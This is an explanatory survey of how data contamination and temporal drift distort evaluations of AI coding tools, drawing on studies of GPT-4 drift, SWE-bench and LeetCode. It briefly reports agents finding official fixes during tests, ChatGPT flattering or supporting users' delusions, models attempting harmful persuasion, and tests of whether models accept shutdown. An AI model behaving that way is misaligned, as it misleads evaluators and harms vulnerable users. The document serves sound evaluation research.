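# Data contamination and temporal drift in evaluations of AI coding tools

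## The dates in an evaluation and what can change between them

AI coding tools are programs that write, complete, inspect or repair software. They run on large language models (LLMs), which companies train on huge collections of text and source code. Researchers evaluate these tools by setting them tasks and scoring the results, often months after the model produced its code, and they often compare the scores with those of a newer model. In the meantime, the test material can enter a model's training data, which is called data contamination. The model, the tasks or the scoring software can also change, which is called temporal drift. In either case, a difference in scores may not reflect a difference between the tools.

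In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) tested whether AI models could find security flaws in code from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. In October 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 18 of 32 flaws, or 56%. Eleven months later, three newer models each found about 80% of the flaws in an enlarged set. The conversations and a preprint about the first round had both been online in the meantime, and the researchers concede that leakage into training data may explain the rise. They could not say how much of it was real progress.

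### How generated code gets a score

Most evaluations consist of a task, a prompt that presents it to the model, the code the model returns, and a way to score that code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set this pattern by testing Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. One description asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The model writes the rest of the function, and a program then runs it against unit tests, which check its results on particular inputs. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and code that fails any of them fails the task.

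The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated solution passes all the tests. A model that receives the same prompt twice can write two different programs, so one attempt per task gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore generated *n* = 200 solutions per task, counted the number *c* that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* solutions would pass:

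$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* solutions, chosen at random from the *n*, all fail. For *k* = 1, the bracketed expression simplifies to *c/n*, the plain success rate. The largest Codex model succeeds about 17% of the time on the odd-numbers task, so the task adds 0.17 to the average, whereas a single attempt would have scored 0 or 1. Across all 164 tasks, Codex reached 28.8% at pass@1.

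Researchers can score code with unit tests, human raters, or a second LLM acting as judge. Those interested in security often use a static scanner, a program that searches source code for known patterns of error without running it. Everything that turns an output into a score, including installed libraries, is part of the measuring apparatus, and the score depends on it as much as on the model. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), researchers added more tests to the HumanEval tasks, and the same models' pass@1 scores fell by up to 19.3%.

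### Which model, and what its training data could contain

A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* documentation page lists the alias gpt-4.1 and the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The format of a name doesn't always show which kind it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names at every new release. A methods section that gives only "GPT-4o", as Belozerov and colleagues did for their first round, doesn't tell the reader which version was used. For this reason, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires papers to report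 the exact version, the configuration and the date of execution.

A model's training cutoff is the latest date covered by its main training data, according to its developer. For GPT-4.1, this is 1 June 2024. The stated cutoffs for a group of recent models in *BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical studies, range from September 2025 to June 2026.

These dates are less exact than they look. "Main training data" often means the data used in pre-training, the long first stage on bulk text, but developers then adjust the model with more data in post-training. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code-generation research, lists pre-training data up to September 2025 and post-training data up to May 2026, so a task from January 2026 would fall after the first date but before the second. The same review found no stated cutoff for the Chinese developers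 DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai in the sources it covers, but *BioStudyBench*, from the same month, lists a developer-published cutoff for a model from each of them. Anyone who relies on a cutoff should record its source.

A model's knowledge can also become sparse well before its stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the reported cutoff from the effective one, the date up to which a model knows a given source such as Wikipedia, and finds large gaps between them. One cause is that web collections gathered in a given month contain many older copies of the same pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025) places the effective cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 date it lists as OpenAI's stated cutoff. An earlier effective cutoff does not rule out contamination, because a model with patchy knowledge of a period may still have been trained on a particular file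 from it.

The release date is a firmer bound than the training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that most providers do not change a version's weights (the numbers set during training) after release, so the weights cannot contain anything published later. Newer text can still reach the model through a web search during the test or through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's words. Using the release date instead of the cutoff excludes usable tasks dated between the two, but that gap has been shrinking. GPT-4.1's cutoff is more than ten months before its snapshot date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026.

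### One timeline

Seven dates matter in an evaluation of generated code.

| Date | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Task published | From here on, anyone who collects training data can pick up the task and perhaps its solution |
| Training cutoff | Where the main training data end, by the developer's account |
| Model released | The last day on which new material can have entered that snapshot's weights |
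| Output collected | The generated code stops changing and becomes stored output |
| Output evaluated | Which tests, scanner rules, raters and library versions produce the score |
| Study published | Prompts, outputs and often the correct answers go online |
| Study repeated | A newer model, a newer apparatus or both enter the comparison |

Contamination depends mostly on whether the tasks were published before or after the model's training cutoff, and that order can differ between models tested on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues collected Codex's training files from GitHub, the code-hosting site, in May 2020. They wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to existing problems; more than ten public repositories contained answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces. The new problems went online in 2021, after Codex's cutoff but about three years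 before GPT-4.1's cutoff in 2024. The same 164 problems could therefore have been in GPT-4.1's training data but not in Codex's.

The publication date has to be the date the material first appeared anywhere. *BioStudyBench* traced each candidate paper to its first appearance and excluded 95 because an earlier preprint existed. Coding tasks need the same check, since a benchmark released this year may consist of bug reports that have been on a public site for five years.

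### Three designs that look alike

Studies that span a stretch of time come in three designs, and each makes different dates important.

In *delayed judging*, researchers store a model's output and score it later, so the dates that matter are those of collection and evaluation. The delay cannot help the model that wrote the code, because the text is fixed and any effect of the model's training data is already in it. But the tools used to run and score the code can change. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, give the example of generated Python code that adds a row to a table with the append() method of pandas, a widely used data library. That call fails from pandas 2.0 on, so the same program could pass its tests in the month it was written and fail them later. Scanner rules change too, and if the judge is an LLM, it has its own cutoff and release date.

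A *rerun on a newer model* gives the old tasks to a new system, which writes fresh code. The relevant comparison is between the newer model's training cutoff (or, more safely, its release date) and the dates when the tasks and the first study appeared. The study's date matters because researchers often publish solutions along with their results. The evaluation dates matter too. If the old score comes from the old paper and the new score from a run with this month's tests and libraries, both the model and the test setup have changed. A higher score could mean a better model, a model whose training data included the answers, or a more lenient test setup.

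*Inspection of old code* gives a newer model stored output from an old model and asks it to find or repair the faults. The score measures how well the newer model reviews code, not whether it writes safer code itself. It matters whether the stored code was public before the newer model's cutoff and, separately, whether a list of its faults was. The old model's cutoff hardly matters. Training on the code alone may make it familiar to the newer model, but training on the list would give it the answers. Belozerov and colleagues used two of the designs in one paper: they ran scanners on old ChatGPT code after a delay, then had GPT-4o and its successors inspect it.

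### Contamination and drift are separate things

From here on, contamination means a model's exposure, before or during a test, to the test tasks, their answers or close derivatives of them. Exposure before the test happens in training. Exposure during the test has become possible because many coding tools now work as agents that run commands and browse the web, and they can come across the official fix in a project's version history. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination more broadly, as information correlated with the answer reaching the system by some route other than the ability that the test claims to measure. This includes new tasks built on a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the reasoning. The paper's "temporal" type, one of five, is still contamination despite its name, and covers cases where the training data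 extend past the event that a task asks about.

Temporal drift is change over time in anything that affects a score: the model, the tasks, the judging software or the environment in which the code runs.

Contamination can affect an evaluation even when no time passes between measurements. *Code Roulette* (2025) reports that most current models solve the best-known tasks from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, almost 100% of the time, and attributes this to the tasks' presence in training data. A high score alone is weak evidence of contamination, because models also score highly on easy tasks. In *Breaking the Silence*, Sallou, Durieux and Panichella (2023) tested for it more directly. They knew that ChatGPT could describe in detail individual bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of faults in Java projects. They asked it to write tests for one of the faulty methods, and the tests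 exercised 71% of the method's branches, the alternative paths through the code. Then they deleted the explanatory comment, renamed the method and its inputs, and asked again. None of the new tests compiled. Drift between the two requests could not plausibly explain this. However, this is only one method, the deleted comment might have helped any reader, including one new to the code, and the same changes made no significant difference to coverage on a second method.

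Drift can occur without contamination, as in the pandas case, where the code breaks for reasons unrelated to any model's training data. Changes to the service running a model can also cause drift. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model ID fixed but notes that updates to the surrounding infrastructure, such as safety classifiers and the logic that selects each next word, occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. These updates could change a score even on unpublished tasks.

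A score can also change by chance alone. On 12 September 2023, Sallou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same LeetCode problem in two separate sessions and got two different programs. A repeat test, which runs the same version twice on the same tasks, measures how much scores vary by chance. Without one, evaluators can't tell whether a gap of a few points between two dates is just chance.

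## When the model changes behind the same name

A program that requests a model by its alias in June may get a different model from the one it got in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), measured how much such a change can affect the answers. At the time, OpenAI offered March 2023 and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers gave all four snapshots the same prompts on eight tasks, which included arithmetic, medical exam questions and programming.

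The snapshots were openly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues later noted in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The study therefore measured the change that reached anyone using an alias when OpenAI moved it from one version to the next, not a change to a fixed snapshot. *ChatLog* (2023), a project that asked ChatGPT the same 1,000 questions three times a day, used such an alias, gpt-3.5-turbo. It cites OpenAI's documentation, which promised to update the alias to the latest version.

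### Worse and better on the same answers

For the programming task, Chen, Zaharia and Zou wanted problems that the models were unlikely to have seen, so they took the 50 newest "easy" problems on LeetCode. The earliest public solutions to these dated from December 2022. Each prompt gave the problem and a Python template and asked for the code only. They submitted each answer, unedited, to LeetCode's online judge, which runs a program against the site's tests, and counted it as "directly executable" if the judge accepted it.

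GPT-4's score fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, or from 26 problems to 5, mainly because of formatting. The June snapshot wrapped its code in Markdown, which uses three backticks before and after a passage to mark it as code. A chat window uses the backticks to display the code in a box, but Python treats them as an error. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code and tested the same answers again, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

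The two results fit together because the first score depends on two things at once:

$$\text{accepted as written} = \text{correct code} \times \text{share of correct code that arrives bare}$$

The last column below follows from the paper's figures, on the assumption that removing the extra text never breaks a working program.

| Snapshot | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing extra text | Share of correct code that arrived bare |
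|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% | 4% |

Both models wrote at least as much correct code in June as in March, but much less of it was in the requested form. Which score matters depends on how the code is used. Software that passed GPT-4's answers straight to a Python interpreter mostly stopped working in June, while a developer who copied code out of a chat window probably noticed no change or a slight improvement.

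Formatting can also make the older version look worse. In another of the eight tasks, GPT-4 answered questions by searching Wikipedia through a software framework called LangChain. Its share of exactly right answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In March, GPT-4 had found the right answer to at least one of the questions it failed, but LangChain couldn't parse the reply because it wasn't in the expected layout. Some of the gain therefore comes from better-formatted replies, but the two percentages don't show how much.

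### Capability and behaviour

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Capabilities come from pre-training, which takes months and companies don't repeat for an existing model. Behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, which companies redo regularly. An update can therefore change how a model answers without removing anything it learned.

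Narayanan and Kapoor criticized two of the tests in the first version of the paper. For code, the researchers had checked only whether the output ran as it stood, so the June snapshot lost marks for its formatting. For arithmetic, they had asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, but used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and almost always "not prime" in June, so the apparent collapse came from a change in its default guess.

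Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the paper to cite the objection, give the code scores with the extra text removed, and add 500 non-primes to the arithmetic test. GPT-4's score on the mixed set still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, but this may not be a real loss. The researchers drew the new numbers at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the non-primes in that range are even or end in 5. Anyone who answered "not prime" to those and "prime" to everything else would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such easy cases from their own set.

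The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut in March, but some of its published answers are consistent with the shortcut. GPT-4 correctly rejected 16450 because the number is even. It then called 4323 prime after stating that 3 doesn't divide it, although 3 × 1441 = 4323.

GPT-4's answers in the arithmetic test indisputably became shorter. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average answer fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Asking for reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points in March but made almost no difference in June. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor said the capability was still there but needed slightly different prompts.

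That view is easier to defend for code than for arithmetic. Removing the Markdown showed that the June snapshot could still solve the coding problems. For prime numbers, nobody in this exchange produced a prompt that restored the March score, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the March version had much ability to lose. Their argument also assumes that both versions share the same pre-training, which is reasonable for two snapshots of GPT-4 three months apart. If the provider points an alias at a new model, that assumption fails and capability can change too.

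They also granted that users may not care about the distinction, since a workflow that depended on the old behaviour breaks either way. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

### How much of a difference is chance

Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, and 27% of the answers changed between the two. They had set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, close to zero. To measure the remaining randomness, they ran each snapshot twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, so chance could account for at most about a quarter of the changed answers.

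A total score can also hide drift. GPT-3.5's response rate on the survey hardly moved, since it answered almost every question in both months, but more than a quarter of its opinions changed. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed because the update corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

Chance could more easily affect the programming result, because 50 problems is a small sample. Treating the two months as independent samples gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 26 to 58 points for the fall from 52% to 10%. For the rise from 52% to 70%, the interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 37, though comparing results problem by problem might narrow it. The study firmly shows that GPT-4's answers became less usable as delivered, but only suggests that its programming improved. Contamination could also explain some of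 the rise, since solutions to the problems had been public for about three months when the March snapshot appeared and six months by June.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how small a change such a comparison can detect. He tested behaviour related to safety, such as whether a model accepts being shut down. His main tests used 30 questions, each worded six ways, and every model answered every version twice. Two runs of the same model differed by zero on average, as they should. In 40 such comparisons on one set of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero twice, as expected by chance.

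He defined the smallest detectable change as one the test would pick up 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and roughly 6 to 11 points for models with more varied answers. Halving the figure takes four times as many questions. A better judge would have helped little, because most of the noise came from the models.

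Applying the same rule and the rough method above to the 50 LeetCode problems gives a smallest detectable change of about 27 points. The change caused by GPT-4's formatting failure was well above that, and the model's improvement was below it.

Kaplan hasn't yet tested his instrument on closed models or updates by providers, which matter most here. He used two small open models and changed them himself by fine-tuning, so he knew what to look for. He also found that readings of an unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers, which is as large as the smallest change he could detect.

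### An alias that reversed in two months

The clearest recent case of a moving alias comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether ChatGPT encourages delusional or conspiratorial thinking in conversation. The study used an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, in which a second model plays a troubled user for 20 turns and GPT-5 grades each reply. SpiralBench's creator had tested gpt-5-chat-latest in mid-August 2025, soon after its launch. Kirgis and colleagues tested the model under the same name in early October.

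In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or support for a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreement. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Results for a second alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, barely changed between the two dates. A change in the simulated user or the grader would probably have affected both models, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal.

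The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence supports the conclusion that a result obtained through an alias applies to the date of the test. Kirgis and colleagues go further, concluding that evaluations lose most of their value if a model can change this much while its version stays the same. That conclusion is too strong, because a name ending in "latest" doesn't refer to a fixed version.

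Models can also change while researchers are still designing a test. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) studied whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice during the work, and older versions were deprecated as new ones appeared. The paper ended up testing three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March, May and June 2025. On some of the most extreme topics, the newest version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones.

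### Testing whether an API serves the same model

Researchers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send prompts and receive answers. They can't see the model's weights, but they can check whether its answers still follow the same pattern. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. A user collects answers to a fixed set of prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, which can be a published copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date.

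The test compares answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts the positions where they agree. If *k* is this count, *p* and *p′* are two answers from the reference, and *q* and *q′* are two from the API, the distance between the sources is:

$$\mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

When both sources serve the same model, answers from different sources agree about as often as answers from the same source, so the distance between the two groups is close to zero. To test whether a measured distance is larger than chance would explain, the user can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart.

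With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught 77% of the altered models in simulations. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints, each one model from one provider, covering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. For the smaller models, they also used HumanEval prompts, which exposed more differences than prompts to continue a Wikipedia article.

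Evaluators can't tell from a detected difference how much a score will change. Across pairs of providers, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their HumanEval scores differed. A positive result is therefore a reason to rerun the tasks. The method also requires a reference for comparison. Closed models such as GPT-4 have no public weights, so the only reference is a set of answers saved at the time of the original study.

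Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper check that can run continuously. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, the word fragment that a model produces at each step. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which show how strongly the model favoured each one. These values vary between requests, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the method compares averages over many requests. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

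Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. They found one on a GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure service, but none on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. The OpenAI result is encouraging for studies that use a dated snapshot served by its own developer. But the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they could have missed smaller changes. The check also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

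Strict equality is also a harsh standard, because honest providers run the same model in slightly different ways. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tolerates ordinary differences in settings and equipment. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 standard endpoints of honest providers and detected a 10% substitution rate with a few hundred requests.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' method to companies that resell access to well-known models. It warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the sample. A model could match the reference on general knowledge and still differ on code.

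### Faults in the provider's service

A fixed snapshot can also give worse answers when the service that runs it has a fault. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently reduced the quality of Claude's responses. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected in the worst hour. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

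Suppose a fault reaches 16% of requests and halves their chance of producing working code. A model that normally passes 80% of tasks would then score about 74%. Many published comparisons rest on gaps no larger than this, and an evaluator working in August would have had no notice of the problem. Repeating the test within the same hour might not have revealed it, since the fault could have affected both runs equally. A second run on another day would have been more likely to reveal it.

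Users had suspected that Anthropic was quietly lowering quality to save money. Simon Willison's post on *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's denial, which says that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't fully check this, but a drop in quality would affect a benchmark in the same way whether or not it was intended.

### Why products are harder to pin down than snapshots

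A coding product surrounds the model with software and instructions that the company can change at any time. After users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was getting worse, the company traced the complaints to three changes in the product (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026). The API was unaffected, so researchers who called the same models directly would have seen no decline.

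| Change in Claude Code, 2026 | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The model thought less before answering, unless the user changed the setting |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Hidden instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% in one of Anthropic's evaluations |

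Two of these problems overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none were present from 11 to 15 April. A researcher who tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 14 April and again on 18 April would have tested two different products with the same name and the same model.

The problems were also hard to find. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't initially reproduce them, and the instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. The bug appeared only after an hour's pause, which is common when people work but rare in an automated benchmark. A benchmark could therefore have missed the problems while developers were struggling with them.

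A setting such as reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model. Kaplan fine-tuned one model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on good advice. The two differed by about 1 point on his test of self-interested behaviour with step-by-step reasoning switched on, and by 30 with it switched off. His test didn't involve code, but it shows that a model's name and version don't fully determine how it behaves.

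GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into code editors, raises the same difficulty. In *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs*, Wagner, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2024) point out that Copilot, ChatGPT and a researcher's own program can all use GPT-4o, but each adds its own software to prepare prompts or filter requests, which can strongly affect the results. Copilot's suggestions can depend on the versions of the editor and its extension, the surrounding code that the extension sends, and instructions that the user never sees. A researcher can record the editor's version and reinstall it later, but cannot do the same for the parts that run on the company's servers.

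Kirgis and colleagues measured how much a product can differ from its API version. OpenAI describes chatgpt-4o-latest as the API version of the model in the ChatGPT app. In the researchers' tests, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the app, while the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI also uses a router, which picks a model for each message, to send sensitive conversations to models that reason at length. The researchers point out that nobody can test this routing at scale with automated requests.

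An API snapshot avoids most of these problems, at least until the provider retires it. The service behind the snapshot can still change, and OpenAI's API returns a "system fingerprint" that identifies the configuration used for each answer. Researchers can record the fingerprint and notice when it changes, but as Wagner and colleagues observe, they can't go back to an earlier configuration.

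## How evaluation tasks and published results reach later models

A fixed model snapshot can still have an unfair advantage if its training data included the test. Test material can enter training data when web crawlers copy tasks from the sites that publish them, or when programmers post their solutions on GitHub. Even if a task is kept secret, the documents it was based on may be public.

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types, according to the defence that each one gets past.

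| Type | What reaches the model | What works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task or its answer, even if reworded or translated | Keeping the task private |
| Derivative | The documents that the task's author worked from | Checking where those documents appeared, or writing tasks that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The later event that settles the question | Asking only about matters still open at the training cutoff |
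| Distributional | Many other tasks built on the same pattern | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details, then comparing the scores |
| Acquired | The answer itself, during the test | Cutting off the network, clearing leftover files and reading the agent's log |

A company that writes debugging tasks from public bug reports can keep the tasks private and out of training data, but the reports and official fixes may already be in that data. The company could use only bugs reported after the model's training cutoff, but the model may have trained on thousands of bugs of the same kind. Even if the company disguises each bug so that familiar patterns don't help, an agent with a web browser might still find the fix.

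The categories are harder to apply than they appear in the table. Two outside raters who used them to classify published evaluations agreed only weakly, with a median kappa of 0.21 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their classifications did show that evaluators disclose little. None of the 38 documents addressed all five types, and only 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination.

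### Contest problems and posted solutions

Codeforces publishes competitors' solutions after each contest, and copies of problems and solutions end up on GitHub. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested whether this had helped GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which both had a training cutoff of September 2021. They gave the models 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They counted how often each problem's name or ID appeared in public GitHub repositories that mention Codeforces, then used the logarithm of this count and the problem's difficulty rating to predict what share of the test cases a model's program would pass.

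For GPT-4, a problem's popularity predicted the pass rate only before the cutoff. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of popularity multiplied the odds of passing a test case by 1.045 (95% confidence interval 1.039 to 1.051) before the cutoff. After the cutoff, the odds ratio was 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014), which means no relationship. If popular problems were easier for reasons unrelated to training, popularity should predict the pass rate in both periods. The later interval excludes 1.045, so the smaller number of new problems doesn't explain the difference.

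The effect is small. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with 100 times as many mentions would have about 22% higher odds of passing, enough to raise a pass rate from 30% to about 34%. The count is also a crude measure of exposure, because it includes repositories that mention a problem without solving it.

The relationship was much stronger on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, where GPT-4's odds ratio before the cutoff was 1.478. The models had to state the answer, usually a single number, without writing a program. A number is easier to memorize than a program, which may explain the larger effect. Neither model solved any of the 72 puzzles from after the cutoff, so there was no relationship to measure for those puzzles.

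Roberts and colleagues also asked the models to recall a problem's title from its ID. If the models had simply learned the problems from GitHub copies, the titles of more widely copied problems should have been easier to recall, but they weren't.

A date split compares a model's scores on tasks published before and after its training cutoff. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *LiveCodeBench* around this comparison, using 511 dated contest problems that LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces published between May 2023 and May 2024. A DeepSeek coding model, which the paper says was released in September 2023, scored far lower on LeetCode problems published after August 2023. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, just after its training data ended. Mistral's coding model Codestral did worse on problems published after January 2024.

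The benchmark has only 235 LeetCode problems, or about 18 a month, so a single month's score is noisy. But the three models' scores fell on three different dates, which a one-time change in LeetCode's problems wouldn't explain.

*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison between programming languages. The researchers had GPT-4o solve 721 LeetCode tasks from 2021 to 2025 in Java, Scala, Haskell and OCaml. The pass rate in Java fell from 52.0% on tasks published before the model's training cutoff to 32.8% on later ones, but the rates in Haskell and OCaml stayed flat. The researchers attribute this to the much smaller amount of Haskell and OCaml code in the training data. LeetCode doesn't offer templates for either language, so people are less likely to have posted solutions in them. If the newer tasks were simply harder, scores should have fallen in all four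 languages.

The study also reports a fall in the Scala pass rate, from 35.8% to 21.6%, but this is harder to interpret. Both figures are below GPT-4o's overall Scala pass rate of 38.8%, so they can't be averages for all the tasks before and after the cutoff. Lang and colleagues divided the tasks into six periods, and the figures may come from two of these.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones show signs of the same problem. *Beyond Passing Tests* applied ten techniques for improving code quality to four recent models. On the two strongest, nearly every technique lowered the score, by up to 9.94 points, on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with extra tests. On problems from contests held after all the models' training cutoffs, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. The extra instructions may have led the models away from memorized solutions, but the strongest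 models were also close to the maximum on HumanEval+, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise.

### Fixes from well-known repositories

Unlike contest problems, which are short and self-contained, SWE-bench (2023) tests whether a model can repair a large existing program. Its 2,294 tasks come from issues (bug reports and requests) in 12 open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code). Hidden tests check the patch. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The projects' own fixes were on GitHub before either benchmark existed.

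Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, asked models to name the file that contained the bug from the issue alone, without seeing the code or a list of files. The models named the right file in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in at most 53% of tasks from repositories outside the benchmark. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) identify the model that reached 76% as OpenAI's o3.

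The 53% shows that a model can often work out the file without having seen the task. Some issues even contain the whole fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 251 patches written by a GPT-4 agent, which found the complete solution in the issue text in 32.67% of cases. Part of the gap between 76% and 53% may come from general knowledge of famous projects, since an experienced Django developer could also name many files from memory. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Liang and colleagues also found that models reproduced the official SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark, which is harder to explain by general knowledge.

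In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built an automated system to create new tasks. It collects issues and fixes from GitHub, installs each project and checks that the official fix passes its tests. The researchers then ran seven open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025. Each model used the same simple agent software and attempted each set five times.

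| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Every model did worse on the new tasks, but the two sets may differ in difficulty. Engineers had removed badly described tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-rebench only uses a language model to estimate task quality. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score even without contamination.

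The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 allow a better comparison, since a difference in difficulty between the old and new tasks should affect both about equally. The March version beat the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 0.6 points on the new tasks. More exposure to the SWE-bench Verified tasks could produce this pattern. However, the 0.6-point gap is smaller than the standard errors of the two scores (1.0 and 1.4 points), and the March version led by 2.6 points on another set of SWE-rebench tasks, from January 2025.

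Batches of new tasks can also differ from each other. GPT-4.1 solved 31.1% of the January tasks and 26.7% of the March and April tasks, although its stated cutoff of June 2024 came before both.

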